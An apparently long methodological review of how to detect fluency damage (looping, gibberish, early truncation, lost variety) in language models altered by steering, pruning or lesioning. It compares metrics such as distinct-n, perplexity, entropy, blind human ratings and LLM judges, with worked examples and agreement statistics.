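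With the same push applied to every token at a constant strength, this share rose from about 0.04 at the start to about 0.18 by turn nine. Herbster and colleagues had chosen that strength from single answers because it made the model compassionate while keeping its language at least 90 per cent as coherent as normal, and someone who read only first answers would also have approved it.

The rise probably occurs because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the model can soon copy a phrase that steering has made slightly too common. Long conversations are somewhat repetitive even without steering, so the researchers also tracked unsteered models and found that steering amplified the repetition.

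The increase in repetition depended on the method and the task. One alternative method left a token's hidden state alone if it already looked compassionate, and otherwise pushed it in proportion to how far it fell short. Repetition within answers then stayed stable over the ten turns. When the researchers steered the model towards honesty instead, repetition stayed below 5 per cent with every method, although those conversations lasted only five turns. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.6, and repetition might have built up faster under greedy decoding.

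### The order in which failures appear

As more of Qwen3-4B is pruned, its output fairly clearly goes from readable text to loops, then to gibberish, and finally to a single repeated token. No other experiment here covers the whole range. TEAL's results fit the first step, from sound answers to loops, but Kim and colleagues counted loops only at the 50 per cent setting and did not report whether gibberish follows at higher ones. The steering maps also show repetition growing with steering strength, but they show no later stage where gibberish replaces it.

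Even in Qwen3-4B, the order in which the failures appear may depend on which layers are removed first. Zhang and colleagues started with the least influential layers. Removing layers in another order could produce gibberish sooner or no loops at all.

The model can make errors in content, as in the fluent but wrong arithmetic, or give answers in an unusable format before any of these signs appear. The damage may therefore begin before the first loop.

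Tezuka and Inoue's results are consistent with the same order, since LLaMA3-8B, the model whose hidden state changed most, was the one that wrote gibberish. But they tested only one strength per model, so other differences between the models could also explain the result. Deactivating 50, 100, 200 and 500 neurons in LLaMA3-8B would help settle this. If the order holds, the model should first loop and then write gibberish as more neurons are deactivated.

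None of these studies counted how often models ended their answers too soon as the intervention grew stronger, so the place of early endings in the order is unknown. The lengths they report suggest that the effect differs between models. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B strongly towards compassion, its average answer grew from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. The cap was 1,024, so most answers must have reached or nearly reached it. The same kind of steering did not lengthen Qwen3.6-27B's answers.

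Lost variety is also hard to place in the order of failures. Distinct-2 fell as Qwen3-4B lost its first twelve layers, but it would have fallen whether the answers were looping or only reusing a few phrases. Telling the two apart requires reading the answers or measuring variety only in those that do not loop.

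## What automatic text measures catch and miss

A program can score thousands of answers in the time a person needs to read one. But each of the usual measures checks only one property, such as phrase repetition or length, so a badly damaged text can still score well.

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so "the cat sat" is a 3-gram.

| Measure | Calculation | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
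|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Different n-grams ÷ all n-grams | Looping, lost variety | Gibberish, early truncation |
| Repeated n-grams | 1 − distinct-n | Looping, lost variety | Gibberish, early truncation |
| Unique-sentence ratio | Different sentences ÷ all sentences | Looping of whole sentences | Loops within a sentence, near-copies |
| Type-token ratio | Different words ÷ all words | Looping, lost variety | Gibberish, early truncation |
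| Self-BLEU | Average overlap of each answer with the others | Phrases that recur across answers | Gibberish, a different loop in each answer |
| Output length | Tokens per answer | Early truncation (short), looping (long) | Any damage that leaves length unchanged |
| End-token share | Answers ending with the end token ÷ all answers | Looping and rambling (low share) | Early truncation |
| Perplexity | Average improbability of the tokens | Some gibberish (high), looping (very low) | Gibberish made of predictable fragments |

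### A worked example

Take the text "The cat sat. The cat sat. The cat sat. It rained." and ignore punctuation when counting words.

- It has four sentences, two of them different, so the unique-sentence ratio is 2/4 = 0.5.
- It has eleven words, five of them different, so the type-token ratio is 5/11 ≈ 0.45.
- It has ten word pairs, including pairs such as "sat the" that cross a full stop. Five are different, so distinct-2 is 5/10 = 0.5.

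If the model produces its end token after the first sentence, the output is just "The cat sat." This scores 1.0 on all three measures because a three-word text has little room for repetition. An intervention that cuts answers short can therefore make a model's output look perfectly varied.

The invented answers about the fishing village, which illustrated the four failure signatures, show the same problem.

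| | Words | Unique-sentence ratio | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 19 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Looping | 31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Early truncation | 18 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Lost variety | 46 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The gibberish gets the best scores. Similarly, distinct-2 rose again when heavily pruned Qwen3-4B stopped looping and wrote fragments instead. The answer with lost variety gets a perfect unique-sentence ratio because no two of its sentences are identical, though they differ by only a word or two. The loop still scores 0.50 on that measure because the length cap cut its last copy short, and the fragment counts as a new sentence.

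Unlike these ratios, which describe one answer at a time, Self-BLEU compares answers with each other. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the remaining answers as references, then averages the results. Fifty copies of one good paragraph score 1, the maximum, but fifty answers can score close to zero even if each one loops on a different sentence. The score also rises with the number of answers, because each one has more references to match. A fair comparison needs the same prompts and the same number of answers from both models.

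### Comparing answers of equal length

Normal text reuses common words as it goes on, so its type-token ratio falls with length. Suppose a passage contains 70 different words in its first 100 and 240 in its first 500. Its type-token ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.48, although the writing is equally good throughout. An intervention that shortened answers from 500 words to 100 would therefore seem to raise variety by almost half. Distinct-n has the same bias, but the bias is weaker for longer n-grams, which recur less often.

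The simplest remedy is to cut the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If the intact model wrote 400 words and the altered model wrote 120, the experimenter compares the first 120 words of each. Answers of only a few words are too short for this comparison, and the experimenter should report how many there were, because otherwise the results would not show these early endings.

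Cutting answers to equal length can also remove a loop that starts late. Measuring the full answer in fixed-length windows avoids this. In a study of speech models, Kim and colleagues measured repeated four-word sequences (4-grams) in 32-word windows that advanced 16 words at a time. They called a window repetitive if at least 30 per cent of its 29 sequences were repeats. They counted a failure only when two windows in a row were repetitive, so that a single repeated phrase would not count.

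The window length limits which loops this method can find. Suppose a sentence of p words repeats without end and all its 4-grams differ. For p up to 29, a window contains p different 4-grams, so the share of repeats is 1 − p/29. A 20-word sentence gives 0.31, just above the threshold, but a 25-word sentence gives only 0.14, so the program would classify the endless loop as normal text.

The count also depends on the threshold, which is arbitrary. In the 20 longest conversations with Moshi, one of the speech models, Kim and colleagues found repetition in 17 at a threshold of 0.2, 14 at 0.3 and 11 at 0.4. After they repaired the model, partly with a repetition penalty, they found none at any of these thresholds, so the choice of threshold did not affect which version repeated less.

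### Answers that reach the length cap

When the software stops an answer at a length cap of, say, 300 tokens, the experimenter knows only that the full answer would have been at least that long. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored.

Suppose five answers have 120, 180, 240, 300 and 300 tokens, and a 300-token cap cut off the last two. The average recorded length is 228 tokens, but the true average could be far higher. The median of 240 is still correct, because the two capped answers would be longer than that wherever they ended. If more than half the answers reach the cap, the median is unknown too.

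A low share of answers with an end token points to looping or rambling. A high share is less informative, because a model that breaks off in mid-sentence also produces its end token. If an intervention made the model end every answer after six words, the share would be 100 per cent. To find early endings, the experimenter can look for answers that the altered model ended itself and that are much shorter than the intact model's. Someone still has to read them, because a short answer may be complete.

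Censoring also affects estimates of how many answers loop. Suppose two of ten answers start looping at token 100, and the software stops four others at token 150, before any loop. One of the remaining four starts looping at token 200, and the other three finish normally. Three loops in ten answers suggest a rate of 30 per cent, but the four capped answers might have looped later. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Kim and colleagues used for conversations that ended early, counts each answer only for as long as someone could observe it:

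share without a loop = (1 − 2/10) · (1 − 1/4) = 0.60

The estimated loop rate is therefore 40 per cent, assuming the capped answers would have continued like the others. This matters when answers have different caps, for example because the limit includes the prompt and prompts vary in length.

### A detector that reported no damage

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested how well common measures detect damage from steering. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's hidden state into thousands of components called features. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts in which it is most active, then check the name by steering with that feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead tried a range of strengths, several features at once, and random directions. They call each combination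 of direction and strength a cell.

Their basic detector resembles those in much other steering research. It marks a text as degenerate if any of three things is true:

- the text has fewer than 20 characters;
- the same word occurs at least six times in a row;
- the same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

A repeated sentence breaks none of these rules, so "The men pull the boats up the beach" could fill a whole page undetected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore added two measures. The diversity ratio compares steered answers with unsteered answers to the same prompts:

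diversity ratio = average type-token ratio with steering / average type-token ratio without steering

They also counted a text as lexically intact if it repeated no 5-gram and had a type-token ratio above 0.60.

One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was most active in disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and generated twelve answers to each. Steering with the feature at a strength of +500 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent. The steered model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and the detector marked none of its 96 answers as degenerate.

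With steering, the diversity ratio was only 0.46, and only 12 of the 96 answers were lexically intact, compared with 89 without steering. Most of the other 84 steered answers went on to repeat their own phrases. One began two sentences in a row with "I ponder on the nature". An experimenter who relied only on the detector would have reported a clean change of style.

| | Marked degenerate | Diversity ratio | Lexically intact |
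|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, −500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Gemma, similar feature, −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Gemma, similar feature, −400 | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |

The Gemma result at −200 shows that steering can change a model's style without this damage. All the answers in that cell used "we" for the speaker, up from 5.6 per cent without steering, and their vocabulary was as varied as before. The detector scored 0 per cent for both this cell and the damaged Qwen cell at +500.

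The diversity ratio can fail in the opposite direction. When the researchers steered Qwen against three features at once, at a strength of −1000, the ratio was an almost normal 0.95, although the detector marked 30.6 per cent of the texts as degenerate. With another three features, at −500, the ratio rose to 1.17 while the detector marked 54.2 per cent.

The diversity ratio controls for the prompt but not for answer length. The test for intact text is too strict for recipes and instructions, whose lists naturally repeat phrases. In one cell with such prompts, only 15.6 per cent of the answers passed, although the diversity ratio was 0.92. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds by inspecting texts and did not calibrate them against human ratings.

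### Recipes filled with invented codes

Steering Qwen against three features at once, at a strength of −500, produced a failure that none of the usual measures captures. The features represented philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, and the prompts included requests for a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. Some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes. One began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave the level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Steering against one of the features alone at the same strength left the practical answers intact.

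The basic detector marked only 4.2 per cent of the texts as degenerate. To count the failure, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a separate rule that flags texts containing at least two bracketed codes in capitals, such as "(CCL)", or a code like "Vc. 100+". It flagged 7 of the 72 texts, or 9.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 18.7.

As a control, the researchers steered the model in 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the hidden state's length and direction about as much as before. The rule found only 6 cases in 2,400 texts. Three were ordinary abbreviations or remarks in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)", and two were loops inside brackets. For the soup recipe alone, the rule found 4 cases in 12 texts with the three features and 2 in 400 with random directions. The invented codes therefore depended on the steering direction as well as the size of the change.

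The random directions also lowered the diversity ratio, to 0.65, close to the 0.56 for the three features. The basic detector marked 8.5 per cent of the texts produced with random directions as degenerate, twice the share for the three features, so an experimenter who used only that detector would have concluded that random directions did more damage.

Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, produced no invented codes in 360 texts, although the detector marked between 8.3 and 54.2 per cent of each set's texts as degenerate. This supports the claim that the codes were specific to the original three features. But the 72 original texts came from only six prompts, so the estimate of 9.7 per cent may not hold for other prompts.

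A rule that searches for such codes is useful only after someone has noticed them by reading the texts, and it misses even closely related damage. Under the same intervention, Qwen's explanation of a car engine repeated "high-pressure, and high-pressure", which neither the basic detector nor the rule for codes caught. Gemma, steered with three of its own features, offered a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". This text also kept the layout of a recipe but lost its content, and it contained no codes.

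### Why perplexity can reward a loop

Perplexity seems to offer a more general test, since it needs no list of known failures. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

The average inside the exponential, including the minus sign, is called cross-entropy. The same model has to score both sets of answers. It should be the intact model or a separate one, because an altered model that loops usually gives its own loops a high probability.

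Scoring the text with another model does not solve the problem, because loops are easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token sentence repeats, and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.99 in every later copy. The perplexity is 3.2 after two copies and 1.27 after ten. Ordinary text with a probability of 0.1 for every token has a perplexity of 10. If low perplexity counts as good, the loop scores better than the ordinary text, and its score improves the longer it runs.

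Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched 50 Qwen features for clean changes of style. A feature qualified if steering made its typical words much rarer, the basic detector marked fewer than 10 per cent of the texts as degenerate, and the cross-entropy stayed below twice its normal value. One feature passed, but its texts were strings of words and commas, such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The commas kept the detector from finding the same word six times in a row. Steering raised the cross-entropy only from 0.33 to 0.41, which was within the limit, but lowered the type-token ratio from 0.62 to 0.09.

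The researchers conclude that cross-entropy "runs backwards" as a test of whether steered text is coherent, because recycled phrases are predictable and a real change of style is surprising. The strings of commas support the point about recycled phrases, but the evidence about changes of style is weaker. The test rejected the philosopher's voice and one other change of style because their cross-entropy was about seven times the normal value. However, the philosopher's voice mostly recycled phrases, and the researchers' own check classed the other case as degenerate, so rejecting both may have been right. Cross-entropy also detected the recipes with invented codes, rising from 0.32 to 1.41 where the basic detector found little.

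Gibberish can have a low perplexity too. Kim and colleagues print eight excerpts of speech-model output and score them with three language models. The readable excerpts had perplexities between 19 and 86, and the gibberish, which included strings such as "of many of of of of a of four", between 3 and 5. Across 2,750 one-minute stretches of speech, the ranges for readable speech and gibberish overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them.

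The entropy of the speaking model's own predictions worked much better:

H = −Σ p(w) · ln p(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of w as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy H is near zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many. In the eight excerpts, H averaged at most 0.16 for readable speech and at least 3.4 for gibberish. H cannot replace a check for loops, because it is often low in loops too. Calculating H also requires access to the altered model's probabilities.

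*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) shows that both low and high perplexity are ambiguous in ordinary text generation. The researchers had a Pythia model continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles, then looked for six-token stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. In texts on genetics, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of such stretches from 1,337 to 8,787, and the texts became more repetitive. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the probabilities after applying the temperature, and a lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier.

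Many of the predictable stretches were specialist terms repeated from the prompt or stock phrases such as legal disclaimers, rather than loops. When Wuhrmann and colleagues scored the stretches again without the preceding text, even those with the highest perplexity were coherent.

In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) exploited this weakness by building four simple text generators that required no training and produced incoherent text by design. On two standard text collections, the generators matched or beat the perplexity of trained diffusion language models. Their output also passed a common check for repetition, which measures how evenly a text uses different words. Even together, low perplexity and a varied vocabulary do not guarantee that a text makes sense.

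Average perplexity can also be nearly normal in text with a good deal of both repetition and gibberish, because repetition lowers perplexity and many kinds of gibberish raise it. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steered Llama models towards values such as benevolence or security. Perplexity was 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, which they describe as minimal degradation, but their default steering method had a repetition rate of 17.3 per cent. They report no repetition rate for the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of the repetition came from steering.

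Their comparison of three steering methods also shows how much a ranking depends on the chosen measure.

| Steering method | Average length | Repetition rate | Gibberish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength adjusted to each input (default) | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Direction from principal component analysis | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Direction from averaged hidden states | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

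The default method produced the least gibberish but the most repetition. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in which examples with and without a value differ, nearly eliminated repetition but produced almost ten times as much gibberish as the default. Averaging gave by far the shortest answers, which may have been incomplete or just brief. Anyone designing a single fluency score would have to decide how many loops are as bad as one piece of gibberish.

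### Where perplexity tracks fluency

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for perplexity. It is a set of tests for programs that rewrite part of a prompt to change a model's behaviour. In one task, a program edits one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. Some edits read naturally, such as "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." Others are word salad: "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

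Five people rated the fluency of 80 edited passages, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. They agreed closely. The rank correlation between their average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Passages with lower cross-entropy, and so lower perplexity, were almost always rated more fluent.

This correlation is compatible with the failures of perplexity in longer texts. Perplexity is very low for loops, moderate for good prose, and high for word salad without repetition. A single edited sentence has little room to loop, so these passages probably varied mostly between good prose and word salad. In that range, lower perplexity means more fluent text. Long answers from an altered model also include loops, where lower perplexity means less fluent text. The correlation may also partly reflect large differences between the four methods,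 since one used GPT-4o, which writes fluently, and another swapped individual tokens.

Graham and colleagues warn that very low cross-entropy often means a text repeats the same word, and their main comparisons include only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They do not say whether they also applied these limits to the 80 rated passages. If they did, the ratings cannot show how perplexity performs on loops.

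For longer texts, other measures can work better than perplexity. One study of ways to condition a model's output found that type-token ratio tracked judged fluency more closely. Perplexity is still useful if the experimenter does not treat lower as better. The experimenter can use the intact model's answers to find the normal range for each type of prompt, then read the altered model's answers that fall far outside it in either direction.

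## Blind human ratings and language-model judges

In a rating study, people score each text on a fixed scale, following written instructions and preferably without knowing which model wrote it. An LLM judge is a language model that scores texts using the same instructions. Both methods produce scores that others can check, which Tezuka and Inoue's informal reading of fifty texts per language did not.

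In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used both human ratings and language-model judges to measure how much fluency a model loses when it is made to write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. They compared three steering methods with fine-tuning and with naming the concept in the prompt. Four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, answered short requests such as "Describe a place" in at most 100 tokens.

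The judge, OLMo2-32B, gave each text 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for the presence of the concept and for following the instruction. To check these scores, the six authors split 1,200 randomly chosen texts among themselves and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing where any text came from.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of texts on which two raters agree is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two readers each mark 5 of 50 texts as broken, and 3 of those texts are the same. The readers agree on 46 texts, or 92 per cent. But if each had picked five texts at random, they would still agree on about 82 per cent, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

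κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

On a three-point scale, a 1 and a 2 are closer than a 0 and a 2. Linear kappa takes this into account:

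κ = 1 − (average distance between the two scores / average distance expected by chance)

All the authors scored a further 30 texts, on which their linear kappa averaged 0.82 across pairs of raters and criteria. They agreed less with the judge on the main sample.

| | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
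| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |

The judge's scores differed from the authors' by an average of 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept. Fluency still has the lower kappa because its scores varied less. Calculated from the published figures, the average difference expected by chance is only 0.44 points for fluency, compared with 0.96 for concept. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between samples with different proportions of broken texts.

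Agreement on instruction following was low (kappa 0.456) mainly because Macocco and colleagues gave 1 point in 176 cases where the judge gave 2. Most of these texts restated or elaborated on the prompt without carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief". The judge's printed instructions reserve a score of 1 for such texts, so the judge apparently failed to apply them. Macocco and colleagues report that, apart from this mismatch, agreement was close to that for the other criteria. They could find the cause only by reading the texts behind the disagreements.

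### What steering cost, and which cheap measures showed it

When steering made a base model write about the concept, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply, at least partly because the texts were repetitive. One model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. Fine-tuning and prompting introduced the concept with smaller drops in fluency and instruction following. In the instruction-tuned models, fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but steering barely raised the concept score. A high fluency score may therefore mean only that an intervention had little effect.

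Macocco and colleagues also compared the judge's fluency scores with measures that take less computation. The rank correlation with those scores was 0.81 for type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity. Perplexity was 4.3 for a text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" and 50.3 for the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?"

The result for type-token ratio probably depends on the kind of damage. Repetition was the typical failure of steering in this study, and the judge's instructions list it as a reason for a low fluency score. An intervention that produced word salad, which scores high on type-token ratio, would weaken the correlation. The correlation is also based on 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, so it doesn't show that the ratio can identify individual bad texts.

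A measure of how close a text's meaning is to the concept correlated even more strongly with the judge's concept scores (0.97). It has a similar weakness, since the carrot loop scored higher (0.60) than a normal passage about carrots (0.54).

### Hiding the prompt until the writing has a score

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people to rate 296 texts from an unsteered model and four steering methods. One of the methods was their own, which is designed to remove incidental features such as topic from the steering direction. Each person rated 17 or 18 texts in about half an hour, in random order and without knowing the method. Nobody saw two answers to the same instruction.

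Raters saw each text on three screens and could not go back:

1. The answer alone, which they scored for fluency.
2. The answer and the instruction, which they scored for relevance.
3. The answer and the target concept, which they scored for how fully the concept appeared.

The order matters because knowing the task can influence how a rater judges the writing. Suppose a steered model answers a request for a soup recipe with a well-written paragraph about islands. A rater who has seen the request may mark the writing down for being off topic, and one who knows that the target concept is islands may forgive an awkward sentence because the steering seems to have worked. Raters who see only the answer can't make either mistake. The LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored the same three criteria in separate calls, so it did not see the instruction or the concept when it rated fluency.

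The software stopped answers at 128 tokens, and some broke off mid-sentence. Raters were told to ignore whether a text felt complete when scoring fluency, so the cap did not lower the scores. This was fair to the five methods, but an answer that the model itself ended too early could also receive full marks. A study of damaged models could instead show raters why each text stopped and ask about completeness separately.

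Before starting, each person rated two test items. One repeated the same sentence three times and had to receive 0 for fluency. The other did not contain the target concept and had to receive 0 for that concept. A rule fixed in advance excluded anyone who failed either item. Passing shows that a rater understands the extremes of the scale, but not that raters agree about milder faults.

On the combined score for all three criteria, people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. The researchers' own method scored 1.01 out of 2 with both. The next best scored 0.50 with people and 0.66 with the judge. This agreement is a useful check because the researchers had chosen the steering strengths that scored highest with the judge, and texts selected this way might not have scored well with people.

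People and the judge agreed much less about the fluency of individual texts. People gave 77 per cent of the texts the maximum score, while the judge gave 59 per cent of them only 1 point. The rank correlation between the two sets of fluency scores was 0.194, compared with 0.548 for each of the other criteria. Xenos and colleagues attribute this to the judge's strictness and to the many human scores at the top of the scale. The many top scores are the better explanation, because texts with the same score cannot be ranked against each other. Strictness alone would not lower a rank correlation, since subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged.

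The human raters also had trouble agreeing with each other. On the 94 texts with more than one rater, they gave the same fluency score 71.1 per cent of the time. If about 77 per cent of those scores were also 2, chance alone would produce agreement of at least 62 per cent. The paper reports a value of 0.780 for Gwet's AC2, an agreement measure designed to be less affected than kappa by lopsided scores. That value shows that most raters found most texts acceptable, but it is weak evidence that they agreed on which texts were flawed.

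Macocco and colleagues found much better agreement on fluency with a similar scale. Their sample included many badly damaged texts, whereas the 296 texts all came from settings chosen for good output. The judges and raters also differed, but the range of damage probably explains much of the difference in agreement. Raters can tell a loop from a good paragraph much more easily than they can rank two slightly awkward paragraphs.

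### Experts and a class for machine failures

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack small grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning. The researchers used transcripts from patients to steer seven models towards aphasic speech, and two experts labelled the models' answers.

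One of the labels was "model scrambles", for machine artefacts such as stray brackets, fragments repeated in a loop and stock phrases. Without this label, an answer that repeated "okay" dozens of times would have had to count as either normal speech or a type of aphasia. Short, broken output looks superficially like Broca's aphasia, so the steering would have seemed more successful the more garbage it produced.

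The two experts agreed on 80 per cent of all answers (kappa 0.76) before they compared notes, and on 96 per cent (kappa 0.95) afterwards. The earlier figures are a better measure of how reliable the labels are, because all 46 labels that the second expert changed were changed to match the first expert's.

When the experts chose among all five classes, most of their disagreements concerned machine artefacts. The first expert put 50 of 181 answers in the scramble class, and the second put 24 of 179 there. In 27 cases the first expert saw a scramble where the second saw a type of aphasia. The first expert's estimate of the mechanical failure rate was therefore about twice the second's, even though their kappa counts as substantial agreement.

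An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did much worse. Its label matched at least one expert's for 55 per cent of the answers, while always giving the most common label would have matched for 47 per cent. The judge labelled two of the 52 answers that either expert had called a scramble as scrambles. It labelled 28 as Wernicke's aphasia and 19 as Broca's. One answer consisted of the word "Question", 171 line breaks, "yes" and "no". Both experts labelled it a scramble, but the judge labelled it Broca's aphasia.

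The instructions may have contributed to this, because they listed the scramble class as "Not human speech (garbled machine text)" without definitions or examples. The researchers left these out to test what the judge already knew about aphasia. An earlier judge in the project had a detailed rubric for brackets, loops, stock phrases and repeated sentences, with an exception for natural hesitation such as "I I I just couldn't remember". A linguist and a clinician confirmed the texts that this earlier judge flagged, but they checked only flagged texts, so their review doesn't show how many artefacts the judge missed.

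The study also shows the danger of using the same automatic scorer to choose and evaluate an intervention. It used a classifier trained on patient transcripts and machine artefacts to choose the steering settings. On the task used to choose them, the classifier labelled all 14 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia as successes, but the experts judged nine of those answers to be scrambles.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

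Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that they mostly do not. The researchers took five models with about a billion parameters each and set some or all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. An LLM judge then looked for the same symptoms in the models' answers and in 6,000 transcripts, most of them from people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Models | Human transcripts |
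|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | 43.4% | 10.9% |
| Off-topic text | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| Unclear meaning | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| Difficulty finding words | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Speech with little content | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The symptoms also combined differently in humans and damaged models. In a smaller set labelled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human texts matched the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 texts from damaged models did. Roll and colleagues accept that some damaged models look more like one type of aphasia than another, but think the differences are much larger than these similarities.

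The figure for loops probably exaggerates the effect of the damage, because the models used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty and some were base models. The paper acknowledges that the repetition symptoms depend on the decoding rule. Neither the decoding nor the use of base models explains why the models almost never showed difficulty finding words. A model always has a most probable next token, so it may have no equivalent of a person searching for a word, and a judge looking for hesitation would find little.

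*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from a different task. It uses seven response categories to compare a damaged model's picture-naming errors with those of individual patients. Answers of one or two words leave little room for the loops that distinguish models from patients in longer texts, so both findings could be correct.

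*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses the types of aphasia to classify failures without assuming that models and brains are organised alike. Its scramble class removes the least human-like failures before the comparison, which partly answers the objection. But the remaining answers will therefore resemble patients' answers more than the models' full output does.

### What a single label or fluency score hides

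*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to label 1.4 million steered texts. An answer was under-steered if it lacked the target concept, successful if it included the concept and coherently answered the prompt, and over-steered if it failed to answer the prompt coherently. Three people checked 600 texts, and kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.83.

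By this definition, an empty answer, word salad, an endless loop and a well-written answer to the wrong question are all over-steered. This is reasonable for finding strengths at which steering works, which was the study's purpose, but less suitable for studying damage. As Zhang and colleagues removed more layers from a model, its output changed from loops to gibberish, but a judge with this single class would have recorded only that most answers had failed. The high kappa validates only the three labels that the judge could choose from, so it does not address this problem.

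The fluency scales of Macocco and colleagues and of Xenos and colleagues also merge gibberish with looping, since both define a score of 0 as incomprehensible or repetitive text. Both require the judge to ignore completeness, so a text that ends early need not score lower. Lost variety can go unnoticed because the judge scores each text separately. If a model gave the same good paragraph for fifty prompts, every copy could receive full marks for fluency.

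A mean fluency score of 1 could come from 50 slightly awkward texts, or from 25 perfect texts and 25 stuck in loops. Reporting how many texts received each score would distinguish the two cases.

Combining fluency with other criteria makes the result even harder to interpret. Xenos and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the scores for concept (c), fluency (f) and relevance (r):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/r)

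The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an excellent answer that lacks the concept gets the same score as a loop that repeats the concept endlessly. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5 in any order, so readers can't tell from the combined score which quality was weak. In the human study, the researchers' method had the best combined score mainly because it expressed the concept better. The separate ratings show that it did somewhat worse on fluency and relevance.

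The same paper's tests of long conversations show why the scores need to stay separate. With CAA, a common steering method, the share of replies that contained the concept went from 51 to 50 per cent over 20 turns, while the share that the judge rated at least somewhat fluent fell from 65 to 13 per cent as the replies collapsed into loops.

Raters can instead answer a separate yes-or-no question about each failure. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) does this for 19 features of language, including invented words, abandoned sentences and inappropriate repetition. Separate questions preserve the differences between texts, but each feature may be rare, which makes agreement harder to measure. The average kappa on 82 texts that two or three speech-language pathologists labelled depended heavily on how the researchers combined the features.

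| How the features count towards the average | Between experts | Between judge and expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.061 | 0.794 |
| Equally, leaving out features that never occurred | 0.215 | 0.381 |
| In proportion to how often they occurred | 0.286 | 0.255 |

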